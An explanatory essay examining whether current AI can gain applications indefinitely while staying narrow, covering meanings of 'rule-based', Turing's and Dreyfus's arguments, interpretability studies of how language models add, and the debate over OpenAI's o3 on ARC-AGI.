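# Can applications of current AI be extended indefinitely without changing the kind of system?

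## The claim and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks people do by thinking, such as reading an X-ray, translating a letter or planning a route. Since the 1950s these systems have taken on more of these tasks, and researchers disagree about what this growth means. Some hold that AI can keep gaining uses while remaining a tool that follows rules within fixed limits, and that adding uses brings researchers no closer to a machine with a person's general intelligence. Others hold that the methods behind these narrow tools produce general capability when given more data and computing power.

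Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads chest scans. The supplier later adds a part that schedules the radiology staff, then one that drafts letters to patients. It could go on to add billing, stock control and other functions, with no obvious end. On the sceptical view, these additions make the program more useful but not more intelligent, because each part does one more thing that engineers prepared it to do.

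That view contains three assertions, and any of them could be true while another is false:

- (A) People can extend the applications of current AI without limit.
- (B) The system that serves those applications stays rule-based and of the same kind.
- (C) This growth neither is general capability nor leads to it.

An application is a use of an AI system for one identifiable kind of task. Extension means making a system, or systems of the same kind, serve another application.

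Part A has a weak reading and a strong one. In the weak reading, people can always find another task for AI. In the strong reading, they could extend it to any cognitive task. The weak reading is compatible with C, because the uses of AI could multiply forever without covering every human ability, just as the list of even numbers never ends but never includes three. The strong reading is harder to reconcile with C. If people could extend AI to every task they can do themselves, a defender of C would have to argue that something other than the range of tasks makes a system general.

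Part B depends on what "rule-based" means, which could be hand-written instructions or any process a computer carries out step by step. Part C combines a description of existing systems with a prediction about research. Someone could agree that a program with ten thousand uses is not general and still expect the same line of work to produce a general one.

### What "narrow" and "general" mean

A narrow AI system is competent only at the tasks, or family of tasks, that its makers built or trained it for. General capability is competence across most cognitive tasks people can do, including tasks nobody prepared the system for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a system with general capability.

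Reference works agree that a chess program is narrow AI but disagree about chatbots. EBSCO's *Artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, an encyclopedia entry, lists generating text beside playing chess as a skill of narrow AI. LessWrong's *Narrow AI*, a glossary entry from an internet forum on reasoning and AI, treats the distinction as one of degree and says that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a fairly large degree of generality because text is a large domain. Even if two readers agree about what a chatbot does, the one who follows EBSCO will count each new use as another narrow application, while the one who follows LessWrong may count it as evidence of breadth.

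A definition can also settle part C in advance. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* reports an influential usage in which AGI, by contrast with narrow AI, would be "a new type of AI". If AGI must be a new type, extending the old type cannot produce it, and C is true by definition. The foundation Open Philanthropy used a definition that supports the opposite conclusion. That definition, quoted in Norling's *How General and How Comprehensive Must Artificial General Intelligence Be?* (2023), is roughly that AGI is AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. It does not depend on how the system works inside. AI that can be cheaply extended to nearly every valuable task therefore counts as AGI, so anyone who accepts the strong reading of A at low cost must reject C.

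The physicist David Deutsch, the best-known defender of C, uses neither standard. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an AGI test for a future model, Deutsch replied that thinking is primarily a matter of choosing one's motivations (The Decoder, *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*). He would therefore not be satisfied by any number of completed tasks.

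### How current systems are made

Early AI programs ran largely on if-then rules written by hand. A scheduling program might include the rule that if a nurse worked last night, she does not work this morning. The programmer has to foresee each case and write a new set of rules for each new application.

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, describes a chess program's task as searching a finite tree of possible continuations for a branch that ends in checkmate or, failing that, a draw. The tree is far too large to search completely. He writes that every improvement since Alan Turing's 1948 design came from confining the program's attention more narrowly to the branches likely to reach the goal, and he takes this as typical of all AI.

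A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers set the weights by training the network rather than writing them by hand. To train a network to read scans, they give it a scan, compare its output with a radiologist's label, and run a procedure that shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough labelled scans, the network can label scans that were not used in training. It contains no written instructions about tumours, although the computer still executes every step mechanically. It is also as narrow as the chess program, since nothing in its inputs, outputs or examples concerns staff rotas or letters.

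Pretraining removed the restriction to a single task. Developers train a network to predict the next token (a piece of text) across a very large collection of writing. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so training favours learning whatever helps the network predict the text, including grammar, facts, programmers' habits and the usual course of an argument.

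*Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, a widely read forum post from 2022, emphasizes how unpromising this design looks. A single pass through GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, performs a fixed amount of computation, so some integers will always be too large for it to divide in one pass. Yet the same network wrote stories and working code. The post also cites Gato, a network that performed 604 tasks, including some in robot control, with a single set of weights. It adds that GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 are effectively one architecture at increasing sizes. This is called scaling, which means increasing model size, data and computing power while leaving the method largely unchanged.

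Reinforcement learning and a harness turn a pretrained network into a current product. In reinforcement learning, developers have the model attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed, such as a program that passes its tests. This training often makes the model write out more intermediate steps, which lets it do more computation than a single pass allows, because each token it writes takes another pass. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Much of it is ordinary hand-written code, so a current product can contain both if-then rules and learned weights.

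The hospital's supplier therefore no longer needs a separate program for each application. It can still build three parts, or it can connect one pretrained model to the hospital's records and instruct it to draft the letters and propose the rota. The model may do some of this badly, but the supplier has extended it without any new training. "Adding an application" can now mean either building a new program or changing the instructions and tools of an existing model.

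### The claim in forecasting debates

The three-part claim turns up often in arguments over when AGI will arrive. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered a prize for essays that challenged its assumptions about AI. One entrant, drawing on Deutsch and the philosopher Karl Popper, stated nearly all of the claim. The entrant wrote that today's computers are faster and have more memory than the earliest ones but follow the same philosophy (part B), and that filling them with more human knowledge will not turn them into persons (part C). The entrant still expected AGI once people understood creativity and consciousness well enough to program them.

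The essay lacks the strong reading of A. It defines AI as a mindless machine that solves a finite set of problems, and attributes unending problem-solving only to people and AGI. The entrant argued that AI cannot, on its own, solve problems that have not yet arisen. This allows only the weak reading, in which people keep preparing machines for each new problem as it appears.

Readers who replied did not accept these claims as a set. One rejected B but kept most of C, arguing that machine learning is a hill-climbing process of trial and error, fundamentally unlike ordinary programming, but that AGI still requires major conceptual breakthroughs. Another attributed about 50% of AI's usefulness to computing power, 45% to data and only 5% to ideas, which suggests that a missing idea would not hold back progress much. This reader also complained that the essay asserted its conclusion without evidence.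 The complaint is partly fair, since the essay's case for C rests on a theory of knowledge and hardly at all on measurements of what trained systems do.

*Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* takes the opposite side, with a median date for AGI of about 2030, and the same dispute appears in its comments. One reader accepted that ordinary AI can generate new knowledge but held that only an AGI would do so creatively. The reader argued that nobody understands how creativity works, so the current approach is not close to producing it. The post's author replied that nobody understands existing networks well either, and people built them anyway. They disagree about whether people must understand general intelligence before they can make it. The reply rebuts the claim that understanding must come first, but it gives much weaker support to the belief that training will find creativity.

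Another objector proposed feeding a network 10³⁰ tokens about cooking. The objector argued that it would become a very good predictor of recipes and nothing more, because such systems predict only what their data contain. This argument for C does not mention rules. It is persuasive about cooking but less informative about the disputed case, a network whose data cover a large part of what people have written.

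Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter dismissed chess programs as mere heuristics, shortcuts that happen to work. The reply was that no one has shown human intelligence to be anything other than a set of heuristics, and that sceptics stop counting an ability as "real" intelligence whenever a machine acquires it. No experiment can settle that dispute unless the sceptic names in advance an ability that would count. A commenter under another prize entry, *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, similarly accused its author of building the belief that AIs are tools into the definition of "symbolic".

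*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, also a prize entry, used part A against part C. Its author feared a machine that could add to its own skills without limit, and saw two obstacles: catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, and the difficulty of extracting causal relationships from observations. Once both are overcome, a single system could add one skill after another. Unlimited extension is the mark of AGI here because the machine extends itself, whereas in the hospital case it was a mark of narrowness because engineers did the extending.

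Later versions of the claim cover broader systems. Mind Matters (2025), an online magazine, argues that neither narrow AI nor what it calls "Wide AI" naturally expands into general intelligence. Its evidence is the disappointing reception of GPT-5, a single release that newer models have since overtaken. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* argues that very broad AI could not stay ordinary, because systems with such wide uses would be AGI or nearly so, whatever their makers called them.

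### Who accepts which part

Deutsch states part C when he writes that giving AIs "more and more predetermined functionalities" will not add up to generality. He still called AGI inevitable, though very hard, according to a summary of one of his talks, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further. According to Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), they hold that AGI cannot succeed, because nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system.

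Two other writers fit the scheme less easily. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes on the future of AI, has proposed that many specialised services could together do what people expect of an AGI. François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests from unfamiliar puzzles, distinguishes skill at tasks from the ability to acquire new skills. The table's entry for the advocates of scaling is based on the 2022 post. An open cell means that the table attributes no view to the author.

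| | A: uses without limit | B: rule-based, same kind of system | C: neither is nor leads to general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsch | Open | Accepts "same kind" for all programs to date: each has a fixed criterion of success | Accepts |
| Landgrebe and Smith, as Rapaport reports them | Open | Open | Accept, since they hold AGI impossible |
| Drexler | Open | Open | Turns on whether a collection of services counts as one system |
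| Chollet | Open | Open | Turns on whether "general" refers to skill or to acquiring skills |
| Advocates of scaling: *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* | Open | Rejects in part: letting models work beyond a single pass is a difference in kind | Rejects: further breakthroughs may be unnecessary |

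## Four meanings of "rule-based"

Part B of the claim holds that AI stays rule-based however many uses it gains. People who call a system rule-based may mean any of four things:

1. **Hand-written:** people wrote the system's behaviour as explicit if-then instructions.
2. **Algorithmic:** a computer carries out the system's operation step by step, whether or not anyone wrote the steps as rules.
3. **Frozen:** the system's parameters (its weights or its stored rules) stay the same once training or programming ends.
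4. **Assigned goals:** the system pursues only goals that others set for it.

Computer scientists usually call a system "rule-based" when people wrote its rules by hand. *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019), which ranks AI machines by what they can learn, reserves the term for programs that apply programmed logic rules to their inputs and puts neural networks in a separate class.

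### Five systems compared

A medical expert system recommends a diagnosis or treatment using rules that its builders learned by interviewing doctors. One rule might be that a patient with a fever and a stiff neck needs a test for meningitis. Such a program is rule-based in all four meanings: people wrote the rules, a computer applies them, the rules stay the same until someone edits them, and the builders decided what the program is for.

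Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, fits almost as well, and American Scientist classifies it as rule-based. Its programmers wrote the search procedure and the criteria for scoring positions, but not its moves. Newer engines such as Stockfish keep a hand-written search but score positions with a trained network.

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, started with the rules of a board game and no example games. It played against itself, and the training procedure reinforced the moves that led to wins. It learned grandmaster-level chess in nine hours. People wrote its search and training procedure and chose winning as the goal, but it judges positions using learned weights. Those weights stop changing when training stops.

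Nobody wrote a large language model's behaviour as if-then rules, although its harness may contain many. Developers usually freeze the weights before release. The text of a conversation can still change how the model responds, but only while that text is in the model's context window. Developers choose what training rewards and users choose the tasks. People disagree about whether training can also leave a model with aims that nobody chose.

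The last case is a hypothetical program that computes the activity of a person's neurons closely enough to reproduce what that person would say and do. Its programmers would write equations for neurons but no instructions about conversation or work. The simulated connections would keep changing with experience, as those in a living brain do, and the simulation would have the person's goals.

| System | Hand-written | Algorithmic | Frozen | Assigned goals |
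|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expert system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess engine (Deep Blue) | Yes, except the choice of moves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero | No, except the search and the rules of the game | Yes | Yes, after training | Yes |
| Large language model | No, except the harness | Yes | Usually, after release | Mostly; disputed |
| Simulated human brain | No | Yes | No | No |

### Which meanings support the claim

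The argument that current AI is narrow because it is rule-based has two premises, that current AI is rule-based and that no rule-based system can have general capability. The argument is valid only if "rule-based" means the same thing in both premises.

If "rule-based" means that people wrote the rules by hand, the first premise is false of language models. The second premise may well be true, but it is then about programs with hand-written rules, which developers of general systems have largely abandoned.

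If "rule-based" means algorithmic, the first premise is true, but the second fails for the simulated brain, which could do whatever cognitive work the person can do. Any AGI that runs on a computer will be algorithmic, so this property cannot distinguish current systems from AGI. A sceptic can avoid this conclusion by denying that a computer could ever reproduce human thought. American Scientist suggests that human intelligence may not be computable. This position is coherent, but it concerns every possible computer program and needs its own proof, which the fact that today's AI is algorithmic does not provide.

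"Frozen" is a more promising meaning for the sceptic, because it describes most current products but not a person. How much this matters depends on what general capability includes. If operators froze the connections in the simulated brain, the result would resemble a person with severe amnesia, who can reason about an unfamiliar problem but will not remember it the next day. That person is still competent at a wide range of tasks but could not learn a new trade over several months. This objection is about continual learning and can be made without the word "rule".

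Most current systems also differ from people in having assigned goals. This does not obviously limit their competence, since an employee who only does what the manager asks may be able to do almost anything. To argue that assigned goals rule out general intelligence, one needs a further premise, such as Deutsch's view of thinking as choosing one's own motivations.

Any force part B has therefore comes from "frozen" and "assigned goals". A writer who means one of these would do better to use that term, because "rule-based" suggests a program of if-then instructions, and readers who learn that language models do not work that way may reject the whole claim.

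### Turing's replies

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered two early versions of the argument from rules. One, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour, starts from the observation that nobody can write rules telling a person what to do in every situation. For example, a driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one, but a fault might show both together. Turing agreed that a complete set of such rules appears impossible.

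He rejected the next step, which concludes that people are not machines. As he reconstructed the argument, people would be machines if they regulated their lives by a definite set of rules, but no such set exists. The conclusion does not follow, because people could be machines without living by such rules, just as a street can be wet without rain if someone has hosed it down.

Turing suspected that the argument appeals to people because they confuse "rules of conduct" with "laws of behaviour". A rule of conduct is a precept that a person can consciously act on, such as stopping at a red light. A law of behaviour is a law of nature as it applies to a body, such as Turing's example that a man squeaks if you pinch him. If the argument is about laws of behaviour, its logic is sound, because Turing accepted that every machine obeys such laws and that anything obeying them is a kind of machine.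 But the premise that people obey no such laws then lacks support, because only scientific observation could find the laws and nobody can say that the search is complete.

Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried number. The program followed exact laws, but an observer could watch it for years without discovering them.

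His distinction closely matches the one between the hand-written and algorithmic meanings of "rule-based". The arithmetic inside a language model is like a law of behaviour, and it does not imply that the model is following somebody's rules of conduct.

The other objection came from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing replied that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to think such machines could be original, but didn't show that they couldn't be. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have imitated any digital machine that did originate things.

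Another version of the objection is that machines never do anything really new. Turing asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not grown from teaching or from well-known general principles. Others say that machines never surprise us. Turing answered that they often surprised him, because people do not see every consequence of a fact as soon as they learn it. He did not expect this to silence his critics, who could say that the surprise came from a creative act of his own.

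His fuller answer was a machine that learns. He estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might write the program he wanted by hand, and said a faster method seemed desirable. He proposed programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He taught one such "child machine" a few things, but thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

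AlphaZero shows that the idea can work. It also answers Lovelace's objection, if she meant that a machine can do only what its programmers already know how to do, because AlphaZero's programmers could not have written out its play. A weaker form of the objection still applies, since the teacher in Turing's scheme hands out the rewards and the machine therefore works towards goals that someone else chose.

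### Dreyfus's regress of rules

Turing had granted that rules do not cover every situation. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that another problem arises even when a rule covers the situation, because someone still has to apply it.

A hospital might have a scheduling rule that a nurse who worked last night does not work this morning. Someone must decide whether a shift that ended at eleven counts as "last night", and whether the rule still holds when a train crash fills the emergency department. The hospital could add a rule for emergencies, but staff would then have to judge what counts as an emergency. If every judgement needed another rule, the series would never end, so at some point people must apply a rule without consulting another. Dreyfus, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, held that they can do this because they have a practical familiarity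 with the situations they live in, which they cannot write out as more rules.

The history of expert systems supports his view of hand-written programs. According to American Scientist, their builders found that experts often could not explain their expertise, and early medical systems made mistakes that no doctor would make. Some expert systems did well in narrow domains. XCON, which chose configurations for a manufacturer's computers, was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year by 1986, although such programs were expensive to maintain.

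The regress is much weaker as an argument against computers in general. Engineers built the processor's circuits so that each instruction takes effect directly, without the processor looking up a rule for interpreting it. The regress ends there, much as it ends for a person in the working of nerve cells. Dreyfus replied that a computer can stop the regress only by starting from data stripped of context, and that nobody can assemble a sense of what matters in a situation from such data. But the regress does not establish that claim about what computers can learn. A trained network learns to respond to context from examples, without anyone having to state what is relevant. When Dreyfus reissued the book in 1992, he judged neural networks more favourably than hand-written programs but doubted that they would generalise as people do.

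### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A network might learn rules during training even if nobody writes them in. Arithmetic is a convenient place to look for them because schoolchildren learn an exact rule for addition: add the units, carry the one, add the tens.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, made of 30 million units called features. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, the researchers mapped which features influenced which others, then checked such maps by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

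They found two paths running in parallel:

- **Rough size:** the model registers that it is adding something near 36 to something near 60. This activates a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit:** the model registers that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. A feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table then activates another feature, for a sum ending in 5.

The model combines the two results. The number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92 is 95, which is the answer it gives.

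When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method, including carrying the 1, but their tracing showed no sign of that method. They explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

The model also used the table entry for 6 and 9 in text that does not look like arithmetic. In one case, it had to predict the year of publication in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had therefore not simply memorised the answer to one sum.

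One path uses an if-then rule that no programmer wrote, "If the numbers end in 6 and 9, the sum ends in 5." The other uses approximations that aren't standard textbook methods. Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases capture a small fraction of what happens in the model.

### Rules or collections of shortcuts

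Earlier work on other models found a similar patchwork. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined four language models, chiefly Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with that component's activity on a different sum and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of the middle and late layers were enough to get the sums right.

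Most of these neurons responded to a recognisable pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of the numbers in that range. Together with neurons that respond to other patterns, it gives 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models were using neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. The paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku look like two such heuristics, one for the range of the result and one for its last digit.

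The heuristics may have more mathematical structure than the word "bag" suggests. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) presents evidence that models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that winds round at regular intervals, and derive the position of *a* + *b* from the positions of *a* and *b*. On a dial that repeats every ten, 36 sits six tenths of the way round and 59 nine tenths. Adding the angles gives one and a half turns, which leaves the pointer at 5, the last digit of 95. A network could add the angles with the identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and allows that models may combine several methods.

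*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that models reuse this machinery widely. When asked, for example, which month comes six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, and later layers turn 14 into February. It does not count round a circle of twelve, even though it represents months in a circle. The researchers identified 28 neurons in one layer that do the addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. When they copied the internal state from month questions into unrelated addition problems, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

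Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared arithmetic problems written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code, and found a compact set of neurons involved in all three. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed it in another, they copied the activity of those neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. The experiments covered only whole-number arithmetic in three Llama models, but they are evidence against the idea that each heuristic works for only one way of writing a problem. A heuristic that works in all three forms has much of the generality that people expect of a rule.

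How widely a learned mechanism applies seems to depend heavily on how varied the training data is. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a pattern puzzle. After seeing "dog cat cat", for instance, the network should complete "sun moon" with "moon". It could learn either the abstract pattern or which symbols usually appear in which position. To find out which it had learned, they altered the network's internal representation of the pattern and counted how often its answer switched to the one the opposite pattern requires.

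With 200 training examples the answer almost never switched, and with 100,000 it always did. In networks with a vocabulary of 100 symbols, the answer switched 5% of the time after training on two patterns and 95% of the time after training on ten. Changing the network's design made little difference. Even a plain network without attention, the component that moves information between words in a language model, learned the abstract pattern. These were small networks trained on artificial puzzles, and Li and Webb do not claim to know how the same process works in large models. The result still bears on part B, because networks of the same design learned a shortcut or a rule depending on their training data. We can therefore predict little about how far two systems will generalise from knowing that they are of the same kind.

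A model that has learned rule-like mechanisms may still be bad at following a rule it is given. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, gave models a written procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to show every step. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, got 90% of the five-digit sums right but only 39% of the 35-digit ones. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit answers came with a correct sequence of steps.

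Barman and colleagues connect these failures to a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 might have been following a rule called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum for those numbers and 5 for everything else. No finite record of past sums shows which rule the person was following. Dreyfus had asked how people apply a rule they already have, whereas Kripke asked what makes it true that they have one rule rather than another.

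Kripke's puzzle applies to people as much as to networks, so it isn't enough to show that people are general and networks are not. Barman and colleagues reply that a community keeps correcting a human speaker, while a model under test faces only a fixed list of judgements. Their measurements are better evidence than the puzzle, although the models they tested were released in 2025 or earlier and they accept that tools might improve the results. A hand-written program would not make the errors they recorded, since a few lines of ordinary code add 35-digit numbers correctly every time. A harness can pass the sum to that code.

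## What would count as a different kind of system

Part B of the claim, that AI stays the same kind of system as its uses grow, can't be judged until someone says how to tell kinds of system apart. For example, two people could agree on exactly how a language model uses ordinary code to do arithmetic and still disagree about whether it is a new kind of system. One might call it new because it combines learned weights with exact arithmetic, while the other might call it the same model with a calculator.

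Writers on AI rely, often without saying so, on five criteria:

- Computation: which problems the system could solve in principle, given enough time.
- Architecture: the layout of the network, such as whether it uses attention.
- Training objective: what the training procedure rewards or penalises.
- Learning after deployment: whether experience in use changes the system for good.
- Boundary: whether the harness counts as part of the system or as equipment that the system uses.

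### From GPT-3 to an agent

GPT-3 learned only to predict the next token. In 2022 OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own attempts, a second network learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning pushed the model towards answers that the second network scored highly. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 (2024) and o3 (previewed in December 2024, released in April 2025) were trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and they write a long chain of thought before they reply. By 2026 the typical new product was an agent such as Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, in which software around the model lets it read files, run programs and keep notes between sessions.

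*Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* counted the move beyond a single pass as a difference in kind. But GPT-3 also wrote one token at a time, so it could already write out intermediate steps, though badly. Training made o1 far better at this. Both models could still work only with what fit in their context windows, whereas an agent that saves files and reads them back can use as much storage as its disk holds. The computer scientist Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that a language model with an external memory can simulate a universal Turing machine without any change to its weights, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can. Judged by what they can compute, then, models became a different kind of system when they gained the ability to save and read files. But this criterion tells us little about generality, because a home computer from the 1980s would also meet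 it with enough storage.

If architecture is the criterion, there is much less change to report. InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3. OpenAI has not published the designs of o1 and o3, but its researcher Nat McAleese described them as still "just" large language models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. Product names are a poor guide to architecture. The Decoder later reported that, according to OpenAI, the released o3 was smaller than the o3 previewed four months earlier and had a different architecture.

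In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a system must change its own structure to suit the problem. None of these systems meets it. A transformer, the network design behind language models, stays a transformer even when a decision tree would do the job better, and Kriuk concludes that scale produces only "broader narrow intelligence". The example holds for a model on its own, but an agent can write and run a program that builds a decision tree, then use the result, roughly as a human statistician would.

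The training objective changed twice, from predicting text to pleasing human raters and then to reaching correct answers. When OpenAI (2025) released o3, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model both how and when to use tools. Going from o3 to an agent therefore mostly extends an objective already used to train o3.

None of these products normally updates its weights while people use it. The agent does keep notes. If the harness counts as part of the system, the notes are a form of learning, because they make a lasting change to the information the system stores. Otherwise, they are a document that an unchanged model reads. This boundary also determines whether the agent's files expand what the system can compute, so it has to be settled before the other criteria can be applied.

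| Criterion | GPT-3 to InstructGPT | InstructGPT to o1 and o3 | o3 to a 2026 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Same | Same in principle, used far better | Larger, if files count as the system's memory |
| Architecture | Same | Unpublished; still language models, according to McAleese | No change needed |
| Training objective | Changed: human rankings | Changed: correct answers | Extended: longer tasks with tools |
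| Learning after deployment | None | None in the weights | None in the weights; notes persist |
| Boundary, with the harness counted | Little change | Some change, where the model uses tools or repeated attempts | Changed |

### What people said about o3

The argument over o3 began with ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles designed by Chollet. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The preview of o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles, and 87.5% when OpenAI used about 172 times as much computation.

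Chollet had not expected this from language models. In September 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) included the line "New ideas still needed". Three months later, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he called o3 a "qualitative shift". He wrote that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced these results, and that "architecture is everything". He also said o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

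Chollet's reason was a theory of how the models work. He pictures an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs. A prompt retrieves one and the model runs it, which works for familiar tasks but fails when the task needs a program that is not in the store. He suggested that o3 assembles the missing program by trying many chains of thought, each in effect a program written in English, while another model judges which are promising. He thought the judging model could go wrong on unfamiliar material, because nothing executes an English program and checks the outcome. He also thought the system depended on reasoning examples labelled by experts, so it could not teach itself as AlphaZero did.

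Chollet said that the mechanism was speculation, but the published token counts fit one part of it. With 6 attempts per puzzle, o3 used 33.5 million tokens on the 100 puzzles, and with 1,024 attempts it used 5.7 billion. Both work out at about 56,000 tokens per attempt. The extra computation therefore went into more attempts, not longer ones, and some procedure had to turn a thousand attempts into an answer. We can't tell from the counts whether that procedure was a judging model or something as simple as a vote.

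OpenAI's staff described less of a break. McAleese attributed the improvement from o1 to o3 to more reinforcement learning and compared the method to the training of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which improved by playing for a clear goal. This account is hard to reconcile with Chollet's guess about labelled examples, and McAleese, as an insider, is better placed to know how the models were trained. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning had shown the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining, and that it had increased training compute and thinking time by another factor of ten. It also called the models a "step change" in what ChatGPT could do. The two claims are compatible because a continuous method can produce a sudden difference for users.

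Much of the disagreement between Chollet and OpenAI comes from the word "architecture". Chollet used it for the whole procedure, including the search he believed was happening, and in that sense o3 was a new design. His evidence does not show that the layout of the network changed. He had better support for his claim that larger pretraining runs alone had barely raised the ARC score in four years. For o3, OpenAI scaled a training objective that GPT-3 never had.

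Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised reliance on neural networks alone, doubted that the result meant much. He argued in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect* that networks still had their old problem of handling cases that resemble their training data better than cases that do not. Nearly everything OpenAI showed was mathematics, code or puzzles, where developers can generate practice problems in bulk. A day or so later, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, Marcus objected that OpenAI had trained the preview on public ARC puzzles and that nobody had tested a version without this training. Chollet agreed publicly that such a test would have been best.

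The released o3 provides part of the missing evidence. OpenAI says it did not train this version directly on ARC puzzles, and it scored 53% at its medium setting, according to The Decoder. The puzzles were public, so its training data may have included some of them anyway, but its lead over GPT-4o's 5% is hard to attribute to special preparation. The drop from 75.7% is less informative because the released model was also smaller and used less computation.

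By July 2025 Marcus had come to describe o3 as a different kind of system. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) argues that o3 stops being a pure language model when it calls a Python interpreter. It becomes neurosymbolic, a combination of a neural network with a program that manipulates symbols by exact rules. Marcus quotes Chollet as saying that this is what the word means. After Claude Code's source code leaked, Marcus extended the argument to it in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. He points to a file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, much of it if-then logic, and declares that "the paradigm has changed".

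Marcus can hold all these views consistently, because in December 2024 he was judging how well o3 generalises, and later he was judging what the products are made of. The number of if-then branches in Claude Code doesn't show how much of its programming ability comes from them, so it can't establish his further claim that Claude Code is better because of its symbolic part and not because of scaling. Testing that claim would require running the same model in a barer harness, and a weaker model in the same harness. Harnesses can matter, as ARC Prize found in 2026 when one model's score differed widely between two of them.

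Other researchers reject the direction Marcus recommends. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award, told Nature that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake", as Scientific American reports. Sutton is predicting which methods will keep improving, but this doesn't settle how to classify a product that already combines neural and symbolic components.

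The boundary matters more as developers build search and revision around their models. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) names the "refinement loop" as the defining theme of that year's competition. In this loop, a system repeatedly revises its program for one puzzle. A developer can write the loop into the harness or train a model to revise its attempts within its chain of thought. The behaviour might look identical, but a critic who counts the harness as part of the system will see a new kind of system in the first case and a better-trained model in the second.

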